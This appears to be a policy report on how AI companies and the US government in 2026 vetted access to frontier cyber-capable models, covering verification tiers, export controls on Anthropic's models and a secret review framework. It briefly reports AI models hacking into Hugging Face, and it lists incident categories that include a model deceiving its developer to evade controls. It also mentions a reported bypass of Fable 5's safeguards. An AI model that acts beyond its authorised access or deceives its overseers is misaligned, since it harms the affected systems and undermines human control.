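| Audit | Reviews flagged work and the customer's security | Power to inspect the customer's premises |
| Suspension | Cuts the customer off | Prosecution, and an order that binds other sellers |
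| Ban on resale | Writes the ban into the contract and looks for outsiders' traffic | Criminal penalties |

A seller can do most of these checks alone, but it needs government data for some of those that matter most against a capable attacker. For example, a buyer with a genuine passport may be under investigation, which only the police would know. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company's guide for applicants, describes two ways to address this. Anthropic reviews applicants for its top tier together with the US government, and applicants for either of the top two tiers must attest that they run background checks. The attestation requires little of Anthropic, but a front company would sign it falsely.

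The ban on resale stops approved companies from passing strangers' requests to the model, which would make the vetting pointless. OpenAI forbids approved customers to resell access, relay requests for others or build the access into a product for outsiders. Anthropic allows some work for outsiders if the customer gets separate permission. For example, a security firm may examine a client's software if the firm's own staff operate the model and the client receives only finished work that those staff have reviewed. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let clients give the model instructions.

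### Glasswing and Trusted Access for Cyber

Anthropic initially limited access to Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026, its *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that selected organisations would get the model to find and repair flaws in important software. The company named eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised them up to $100 million in usage credits.

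In June, Anthropic added about 150 more organisations to Project Glasswing, in over 15 countries. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledges that the original group had underrepresented power, water and healthcare. The company chose organisations where a successful attack on their software would be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). BT was the first British firm to join publicly (Hale, *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing*, 2026), and Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* described a small number of undisclosed Indian organisations.

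Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need such capabilities. The programme had about 200 members in June, so it reached well under 1% of them.

In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the company was expanding access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, with automated identity checks handling much of the vetting. OpenAI argued for objective criteria and said it should not "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this wider access with the roughly 40 organisations then getting Mythos Preview.

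The two companies' approaches have since become more similar. OpenAI now calls its scheme Daybreak, and in August it added two tiers, Blue and Red, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reported. In October, Anthropic opened three tiers to applicants and began moving Glasswing members into the highest.

| Tier | Who may apply | What approval allows | Main limits |
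|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Studying malware, checking whether reported flaws are real | Decision in about two days |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | 75 users; two weeks or longer |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations with authority to test critical systems | Break-in tests of power grids, flight systems and the like | 25 users; no target date |
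| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Fewer refusals in defensive work | Excludes OpenAI's strongest models |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on the strongest general models, and a specialised cyber model | Stronger verification |

OpenAI further restricts access within the Red tier. In November, it released GPT-6 Cyber to only a small number of approved customers, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026). Customers need separate approval for the model and must connect from internet addresses they have registered in advance. OpenAI also trained the model to stay within the scope a researcher sets, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*. This training is a useful addition to vetting because an approved tester can be wrong about which systems a client has agreed to include.

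### Who gets turned away

An October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gave several reasons why an organisation might not qualify. Its main business may not be defensive work, or Anthropic may be unable to confirm who it is. It may operate where somebody could divert the capability or legally compel the organisation to share it. Anthropic is also more cautious about companies that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, and worries about what those customers would do. These companies could include an American defence contractor that an export official might consider one of the safest buyers available.

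Independent researchers can get only the lowest tier of access at Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's lowest tier, Defense Access, includes its Mythos models. OpenAI's, Daybreak Blue, loosens the safeguards on some models but keeps the standard ones on GPT-6 Astra and both GPT-6.2 models. OpenAI says it is working on extending Astra's looser settings to Daybreak Blue members.

According to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide, Daybreak is not available in every region, and support staff cannot override a failed verification or describe the checks behind it. An impostor could use a detailed explanation to learn what to fix, but secrecy also leaves an honest applicant unable to correct a mistake.

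### Why biologists are harder to approve

Biologists have fewer routes to approval. Anthropic's verification programme changes only the cyber safeguards, so the biology safeguards still apply to a virologist who joins it. The company has planned a separate arrangement for a few researchers. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it described a special access programme for vetted customers in biodefence and the life sciences.

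Sellers have less to check when a buyer wants help with biological research than with security testing. A hospital can authorise a break-in test of its own computers, and a seller can ask for proof that it did. Nobody can give equivalent permission for work that risks a pandemic. The nearest substitute is approval by an institution that reviews the safety of its own research, but its reviewers may have little experience of work done entirely on a computer. A buyer may also truthfully state a purpose such as "vaccine research" for work that would be dangerous in other hands.

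Proposals to limit who can use biological design tools are usually called managed access. NTI recommends that governments give developers guidance on safeguards such as screening users' requests and limiting access to legitimate users. A developer could leave most of a tool's functions open and require approval only for those that predict or change dangerous properties of viruses. This would burden far fewer people than closing the whole tool.

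Managed access, however, requires someone to host the model. A university group that publishes its weights has no accounts to suspend, and one that keeps them has to pay for servers and for staff to read applications. Few groups have begun to do this. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* counts the Evo models among the few biological design tools with any safeguards, and their safeguard is that some data was left out of training, which users can add back. A public body could run a shared service for several university tools so that each laboratory need not set up its own vetting office.

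### Controls on pathogens and synthetic DNA

American biologists already work under a strict access scheme. The select agent rules cover 63 pathogens and toxins, by CSIS's count. A laboratory that wants to hold one must register with the government and name an official responsible for compliance. The FBI checks each person who will have access against criminal, immigration and terrorism records. Laboratories need approval before transferring a sample, and inspectors visit to compare the stock with the records.

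This works for a few hundred laboratories whose freezers inspectors can check, but it cannot rule out misuse by a trusted insider. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, although he died before any trial and some scientists dispute the evidence. The government later began continuing assessments of staff who work with the most dangerous agents.

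Sellers of synthetic DNA, who manufacture genetic sequences that customers send in, use a lighter method. A careful supplier compares every order with sequences from a list of controlled organisms, then looks into the customer if it finds a match. Most orders go straight through. For international orders, the list also includes export-controlled organisms, which brings it to about 150 entries.

CSIS argues that lists of this kind will fail once AI can design a dangerous organism that is not on them, which CSIS considers well beyond current systems. It recommends judging orders by what a sequence does as well as what it resembles. Existing screening can also miss known pathogens. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had filled their disguised orders for pieces of DNA from the 1918 influenza virus.

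AI developers can borrow much from both schemes. They can approve named people within an approved institution, as under the select agent rules. Anthropic's limits of 75 and 25 users resemble this approach. They can also check every order lightly and investigate only a few customers, as in DNA screening. In both schemes, the seller or regulator keeps watching after the initial approval.

Speed and volume make it harder for an AI company to check customers than for a DNA company. A DNA company has days between order and delivery, so an employee can call the customer. An AI customer expects an answer in seconds, and on a service that handles millions of requests a day, no staff could call everyone an automated screen stopped by mistake. The seller therefore has to check customers' identities before they start using the service.

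Hosted access lets an AI seller stop a suspicious project halfway through, an advantage over the older controls on pathogens and DNA orders. A laboratory cannot take back a pathogen it has sent, and a DNA company cannot easily recover a shipped order.

An attacker can also spread requests across several sellers. A DNA supplier does not normally see what a customer ordered elsewhere, and a developer does not see what its customer asked a rival's model. Sellers could exchange warnings about accounts they have closed, but they would need privacy rules and a way to remove names added by mistake.

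### Ten attackers among a million customers

Neither company's guide gives error rates for its checks, so these figures are illustrative. Suppose a seller has 1,000,000 customers, 10 of them malicious, and uses a check that catches 95% of malicious customers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. That accuracy would be impressive for any test of people's intentions.

| | Malicious customers | Honest customers |
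|---|---|---|
| Total | 10 | 999,990 |
| Flagged | 9 or 10 | About 10,000 |
| Passed | 0 or 1, on average | About 990,000 |

Only about one in 1,050 flagged customers is malicious. If the seller bans everyone flagged, it loses 10,000 honest customers. If its staff instead spend an hour on each case, five people will need about a year. A much better check that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of honest customers would still flag about 1,000 of them.

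The check also leaves about a 40% chance that at least one of the ten attackers gets through. That might be acceptable if the attackers were after stolen passwords, but even one may be too many if they want help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people. The seller therefore still needs logs and the ability to suspend an account.

With a small approved list, a larger share of flagged applicants are malicious. Suppose 1,000 organisations apply, and five are fronts for attackers. The same check flags about five fronts and ten honest applicants. Roughly a third of the flagged applicants are malicious, so staff can justify spending several days on each, calling referees and asking for more documents.

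But the short list also excludes honest customers who never had a realistic chance of joining it. If the seller approves 985 organisations and refuses the rest of its million customers, it withholds the capability from about 999,000 honest ones. The check's error rate does not include them, although a hospital that cannot get help repairing its software is as exposed as one that a classifier blocked by mistake.

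A seller can combine the two approaches by screening everyone lightly and asking only flagged customers for proof of identity and purpose. If the second check had the same error rates as the first and failed independently of it, the seller would stop about nine attackers and wrongly refuse about 100 honest customers. That assumption of independence is optimistic, since a well-prepared impostor may pass both checks. Still, this is probably the best model for requests that are usually harmless. The short list makes more sense for a capability that few people need and that a single attacker could use to do great damage.

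Repeated applications can weaken either approach. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, which is fair to someone who sent the wrong certificate. But an attacker with an independent 5% chance of approval on each attempt would have about a 40% chance of being approved within ten attempts. Sellers therefore need to compare each new application with earlier ones, including those submitted under other names.

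### Front companies and stolen accounts

A front company has a real registration and a plausible website but hides who controls it. Anthropic asks small testing firms for a registration at least a year old, two testers with professional certificates, public information about their services, and recent evidence of work for a client. A criminal group could wait a year and build a website, but it would find it harder to recruit qualified people who will lend their names and to invent a client who can confirm the work by telephone.

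Anthropic also accepts some evidence that shows skill more than honesty. A security company can support its application with a recent credit in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities for discovering a flaw. Greg Otto, a reporter who can't code, found a critical flaw with free AI models, so attackers can earn such credits too, and the credits will become weaker evidence as models improve. A reference from someone who authorised the applicant's previous work should remain useful for longer.

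Stealing an approved account may be easier than setting up a front, because the thief inherits the approval. OpenAI requires individual members to sign in with a physical security key, a small device that a remote thief with only a password would not have. Anthropic requires organisations to replace the digital keys that their programs use at least every seven days, and will stop accepting such keys for its Defense tier on 15 December 2026.

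These measures do little against an employee who misuses a legitimate account. Seat limits help by restricting how many people have access. If 200 organisations had 25 users each, the seller could not know all 5,000 people personally, but it could investigate unusual behaviour.

Automated checks can also fail for many people at once. OpenAI discovered a technical fault in its verification process, removed Daybreak Blue access from the affected individuals and told them to apply again. It apologised, but some defenders had lost access through no fault of their own. A seller could reduce the damage by letting such customers keep access for a short period while they verify themselves again, at least if their recent use looked normal.

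### Nationality and privacy

A seller can verify a buyer's identity without learning their nationality. When the US government barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it cut off every user. An IP address gives a rough location at best. A passport shows one citizenship but may not show another, and a driver's licence, which Anthropic accepts as identification, usually doesn't show citizenship at all.

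When a company buys access, the developer may know the employer but not each employee's citizenship or immigration status, which it would need under the American rule on deemed exports. Employers that handle controlled technology already keep such records, so they could certify which staff qualify. For millions of individual subscribers, a seller would have to collect the documents itself. That would mean gathering a great deal of personal information for a test that would exclude harmless foreigners and still admit domestic terrorists.

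Logging raises the same kind of problem. A security team may give the model a list of unrepaired flaws, and a hospital's software may contain patients' details. Storing all of this gives thieves a strong reason to break in, but a seller that stores nothing can't search for misuse afterwards.

Both companies are looking for compromises. Anthropic normally requires members of its programme to let it retain data, but it exempts some organisations and plans to let eligible customers keep the records in cloud storage they control. OpenAI warned in April that it may know less about users who reach its models through other companies' platforms, and that it may limit their access to permissive models. Storage under the customer's control is sensible for a hospital but would be less so for a front company, unless the seller could read flagged exchanges and prevent the customer from deleting them.

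### Does vetting favour large companies and rich countries?

Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Access has become a competitive advantage, and the companies that grant it also make money from it. Several of the first Glasswing partners sell security products, and a small rival without the model might lose customers to them even if its staff were better.

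The eleven outside partners named in April were all American. US organisations were also the first to regain access to Mythos 5 after the June suspension, about 100 of them according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*. The evidence that sellers accept adds to this US advantage, because security audits and professional certificates cost money, and a company in a poor country may do good work without either.

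There is a strong case for giving large suppliers access first. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, every hospital that installs the fix benefits, including hospitals that could never have joined Glasswing. Giving access to a hundred makers of widely used software may therefore protect more people than giving it to a hundred individual hospitals. The case is weaker for specialised or locally written programs, which may have no large supplier. It also doesn't justify letting a security vendor use the model to improve its own products while its competitors are denied access.

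Reserving places for public-interest work would answer part of the objection. Volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software, and approval does little for them if they can't pay for the model. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations in April. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced an additional fund of $35 million in credits. Maintainers can also apply for Defense Access as individuals, so those who maintain a free patient-records program would no longer need to be on an invited list.

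Appeals would help applicants whom the seller had misjudged. Applying again to the same company is a poor substitute, especially if the company gives no useful reasons for its refusal. The select agent rules let people challenge a refusal in writing. An AI seller could do something similar, with a deadline and a reviewer who had no part in the first decision. The reviewer could see any reasons that were too sensitive to share with the applicant.

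Access for allies is the hardest part to settle by company policy. A British or Indian operator may need the same tools as an American one, and allied governments are well placed to confirm which of their utilities and hospitals are genuine. But Anthropic also considers whether local law could compel a customer to share its access. A hospital may fail that test because of its government's powers and have no way to improve its application.

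A seller can give such a hospital the model's results without giving it access to the model. In its August announcement, Anthropic argues that direct access creates the greatest risk because a malicious user can steer the model toward an attack, and that a customer who receives only a repair or an alert has much less opportunity to do this. Its Claude Security product now uses Mythos 5 to scan customers' code and report flaws with suggested repairs, and partners are building the model into their own products. These services could extend protection well beyond the approved list. But a list of unrepaired flaws is also useful to an attacker, so the seller still has to confirm that the customer owns the code. The services also give more business to the security companies that already have access to the model.

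## How did the United States restrict frontier models in 2026?

Until June 2026, American developers decided for themselves who could use their strongest models. Over four weeks that month, the federal government announced a voluntary review scheme, imposed a licence requirement that took two of Anthropic's models off the market, and asked OpenAI to hold back a launch.

### The order of 2 June

President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026) gave officials 60 days to build, among other things, a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. A model above the test's threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models cross the threshold after consulting White House and cybersecurity officials.

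The other was a voluntary framework for developers. A developer could ask whether an unfinished model would count, let the government examine it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who would get it early. Officials had earlier considered a 90-day review, according to Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*. The review happens before the partners get the model, and the order doesn't limit how long they have exclusive access, so a developer that took part might wait much longer than a month to reach ordinary customers.

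The same part of the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Even so, *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the order provides the government test a mandatory scheme would need to detect when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. But the order mentions only cyber capabilities, not the help with biological weapons that Anthropic's trials had begun to detect.

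The order also directed agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Ten days later, a government action left everyone without access to the strongest of those tools.

### The licence letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, more than seven weeks before the framework was due. Several sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said officials had told the company that this release would be the framework's first test case. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. If so, officials approved the model and then restricted it within days, without publishing a standard for either decision.

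By Friday 12 June, the government had received a report that someone had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials first phoned the company and asked it to withdraw Fable within 90 minutes, without giving details. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. From then on, Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any other country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere, including inside the United States. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that the requirement would last "until further notice" and that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

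Export officials call this an "is-informed" letter. It privately tells one company that it needs a licence for exports that would not otherwise require one. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said that such letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which do review licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). The Bureau could therefore impose the licence requirement with fewer checks than a single licence application would go through.

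News reports differed on whether Lutnick gave a reason for the restrictions. A Bloomberg story carried by News Times said he gave no basis for them. Reuters reported that he feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Both reports could be true if Lutnick named a risk but offered no evidence for it. That would also fit Anthropic's complaint in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

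Lawyers disagree about whether export law applies to a model that customers use over the internet. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada has sued to overturn the letter.

### Why every customer lost access

As written, the requirement would have let Americans keep using Fable 5. But Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were American, and the order took effect immediately.

The possible fines made it very risky to guess which users were American. The maximum civil fine is at least $374,474 per violation. If the Bureau had counted each user as a separate violation, Anthropic could have been fined about $374 million for mistaking 1,000 foreign users for Americans. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to the model. Any cautious legal department would have excluded everyone rather than risk admitting some foreigners.

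The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, both in the United States and abroad. This could be counterproductive in an emergency, because some of the people who know how to repair a model's safeguards may lose access to it.

The shutdown protected the public better than the letter's nationality test alone would have. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality instantly, an American criminal who knew of the bypass could have kept using Fable 5. The controls stopped attackers in the United States only because the company couldn't apply the test, but they stopped every honest customer too.

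Only a small group of approved organisations had access to Mythos 5, and their version already lacked many of the safeguards that someone had reportedly bypassed in Fable. A fear of foreign spies could still justify restricting Mythos, since a spy might work at an approved organisation or take over its account. But that fear does not explain why access to Mythos had to end on the same day, before Anthropic could check the few organisations involved.

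### Two accounts of the same weekend

An unnamed senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" had led to the controls. The official said the company dismissed the government's first warnings and could have avoided the letter by taking them seriously. People close to Anthropic replied that it had never refused to fix anything and that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. Neither side has published a record of the calls, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Even if Anthropic was dismissive, only a danger would justify a licence requirement.

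Anthropic argued that there was little danger. It tested less capable models on the software flaws in the bypass report and said that its own older Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could all find them. All eight models that Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the report's demonstration involving one flaw. In its June statement, Anthropic called the flaws minor and already known. It added that if every narrow bypass justified a recall, no developer could release a new frontier model.

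These tests were relevant because an attacker who could get the same result from a free model gained almost nothing from the bypass. Anthropic had an interest in the answer, but Commerce had the report and could have repeated the tests in an afternoon. The government's better reply is that the tests covered only what the bypass had produced so far. Someone more skilled might have got further with it, and nobody could be sure on the first evening. That uncertainty was a good reason to pause for a few days while both sides investigated, but a much weaker reason for a worldwide licence requirement with no end date.

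Kessler told the House hearing that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether the Bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers later tested both the original and the repaired safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's summary is accurate, the department's own experts thought well of the safeguards whose weakness had prompted the letter, though strong safeguards can still have a serious flaw.

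An earlier dispute with Anthropic made the government's motives harder to judge. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the administration had put it on a national security blacklist. The letter could have been based purely on technical advice or motivated by a grudge, and outsiders couldn't tell which because the government published no reasons.

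More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter on 14 June asking the government to lift the restrictions. Four days later, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions. *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) asked whether other models had the same capability, whether officials had judged them all by the same standard, and whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem first. It also asked what would have to happen for the controls to end.

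### How the controls ended

Lutnick relaxed the controls in a second letter on 26 June. Anthropic could now give Mythos 5 to organisations on a list, their foreign employees, and its own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed under the original requirement, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

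The version with fewer safeguards therefore became available again first. This makes sense if checking customers protects better than filtering the model, because Anthropic and the government knew who would be using Mythos. But for four days, only listed utilities could use AI to repair their systems.

On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing the Bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by them. Fable returned to general sale the next day. By then Anthropic had trained the new classifier against the reported technique. On the day the controls ended, it also published four commitments:

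- For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give chosen government bodies earlier access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside the testers.
- It will quickly investigate significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, tell the government about them, and share the repaired safeguards for independent testing. Officials will also see its reports on attackers before publication.
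- It will set up teams for joint research on AI security and supply computing power for government tests.
- It will work with the government and its competitors on a shared, voluntary standard for testing and security.

Some of this was not new, since Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years. These promises also may not have been what ended the controls. Lutnick's letter of 26 June mentions a commitment to work on "protocols and standards and releases" without elaborating. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* said it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* added that nobody had explained how Anthropic would keep foreign nationals out, which was all the rule had required. Anthropic no longer had to do this, because the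 Bureau dropped the requirement.

Another developer could learn from this outcome that cooperation and a better classifier were enough for Anthropic, but not whether either would have been enough alone or how good the classifier had to be.

### GPT-5.6 and a request without a letter

While Anthropic was still negotiating, the White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology asked OpenAI to limit the first release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

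OpenAI agreed. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic, it opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", Quartz (2026) reported. Officials were doing roughly what the Bureau does for exporters, but for one company's launch and without the formal paperwork.

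OpenAI presented its decision as voluntary, and Fortune (2026) also contrasted it with Anthropic's situation. But in a blog post that Cybersecurity Dive quotes, the company said that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from defenders, businesses and foreign partners. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported that the administration cleared a wider launch on 8 July and that OpenAI released the model broadly the next day. The limited stage had lasted 13 days.

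| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A small group of approved organisations | OpenAI had not released it |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers | OpenAI had not released it |
| 26 June | No customers | Organisations on the government's list | About 20 companies |
| 1 July | The public | Listed US organisations, with talks about adding more | About 20 companies |
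| 9 July | The public | Approved organisations | The public |

Asking a company before a launch disrupts less than ordering a recall afterwards. OpenAI received its request before GPT-5.6 launched, so no hospital suddenly lost a model it was using for security work. But an informal request gives a company less to challenge. Anthropic could point to a letter, a legal power and a date on which the controls ended, whereas OpenAI had only a request from officials who had watched another department shut down a competitor's product two weeks earlier.

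### The framework finished in August

The White House said on 3 August that it had completed the voluntary framework on time, but did not publish it. The order had classified the cyber test and its threshold but not the framework, and an official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

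Officials presented the framework to companies the next day. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller firms among those attending. The companies at the meeting agreed to the framework, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). They were not allowed to scan or photograph the document, so even they have had to work largely from memory.

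Most of what the public knows comes from people at those meetings. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that a covered model is a closed one (its developer keeps the weights) with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define either term. A broad reading of "national security risks" could include biological weapons, which the order's cyber test leaves out. During the 30 days, the models stay in high-security environments, with limits on which employees can use them and detailed logs of who does. Officials from several agencies review the models and want to see them close to their final form. This is sensible because an early version may lack the abilities and safeguards of the one customers will get, but it also means that a developer learns of any problem the review finds only when the model is nearly ready to sell.

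The framework excludes open-weight models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP*, for the Daily Signal, that officials told companies the same day that the framework might later include these models. As it stands, a developer faces 30 days of government testing unless it releases its model's weights. Few companies would publish a model worth billions of dollars to avoid that. But the exemption covers releases that nobody can reverse, and in June an open-weight model had found the same flaws as Fable 5.

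According to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), the framework also has no procedure for developers to tell the public when an unreleased model causes harm. In July, OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, and Anthropic later confirmed three similar incidents involving its own models. Limits on sales can't fill this reporting gap, because unreleased models have no customers.

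Who gets early access is still unclear. In August, Axios could not establish which organisations counted as trusted partners or whether foreign governments could qualify. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October Conner (2026) also asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether foreign governments could qualify. The best public evidence of how partners are now chosen comes from the companies. By October, for example, Anthropic and the US government were jointly reviewing applicants for the top tier of Anthropic's cyber programme. This resembles the joint choice of partners in the June order, but outsiders can't tell whether the review follows the framework or is a separate arrangement.

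The need to keep the test questions secret does not justify withholding a deadline, a list of the participating offices, or the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy institute, called the decision not to publish "baffling".

Secrecy also favours companies that are already ahead. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the framework published. Most smaller developers lose little for now because they have no model near the threshold, but a company about to reach it loses more because its largest competitors have read the rules and helped to edit them. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* also reports worry in the industry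 that companies will not volunteer for a review they know so little about.

### Why critics call it licensing

A licensing scheme makes it illegal to sell without permission. The framework is not one, because the order rules out licensing and no published rule punishes a developer for not taking part. Critics argue that it works like one anyway. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said on 26 June that the order had created a "de facto involuntary" approval system, and that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, told Semafor that the result would be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than what the Biden administration had done.

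The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the fullest case, arguing that the administration now sets the standards, chooses who gets a model early and decides when the public can have it, and that the controls on Anthropic are an implicit threat to anyone who refuses. In its hypothetical example of abuse, officials name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but leave out the Democratic National Committee. It offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, but the example shows why the criteria for choosing partners shouldn't be secret.

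The best test of whether a scheme is voluntary is what happens to a company that refuses. Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler roughly that question in July. Kessler answered that companies now know the Bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the route in the executive order. That answer makes it hard to call the framework voluntary for frontier developers, though the label is still fair for open-weight developers and companies with weaker models.

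The August framework may be worse for developers than the phrase "de facto licensing" implies, because it brings the delay and uncertainty of a licence without most of the protections. An applicant for an ordinary export licence knows which form to fill in, which agencies will read it and when they are supposed to answer, even if the answer often comes late.

### What the bills in Congress would change

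Members of Congress have made three major proposals to replace this arrangement with a statute, but none had become law by 4 December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), all three would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ mainly in how early the regulator intervenes.

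| Procedure | Who decides | On what evidence | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of 12 June | The Commerce Secretary | An evaluation that the government did not publish | Three days after release, with immediate effect |
| August framework | The NSA director on coverage, several agencies on the review | A classified cyber test and access to the model | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |
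| FRONTIER Act | A Commerce regulator | Evaluations; the July text also drew on outside audits and incident reports | When the regulator finds a model dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | A Commerce regulator | Evaluations | Before release, which needs approval |
| SAFE AI Act | A Commerce regulator | Reports from government evaluators inside the companies | During development as well as after it |

The FRONTIER Act has the longest public history. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with four co-sponsors. They drew it from a 269-page draft they had circulated in June, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. That draft met opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

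The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026) treats a developer's precautions as acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This would let a regulator consider what defenders lose when a model becomes unavailable. There is no public sign that anyone considered this on 12 June. But benefits and catastrophic risks are very hard to measure, so two honest officials could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

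Developers would also have to report critical safety incidents, including several kinds that count even if no one is harmed. Among these are a thief gaining access to a model's weights, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, and a developer losing control of a model. The Hugging Face break-in would probably count as a loss of control. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the bill also orders GAO, Congress's auditor, to check annually whether the companies that audit AI developers remain independent of them. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Transformer reports that the new version sets no binding federal safety standards.

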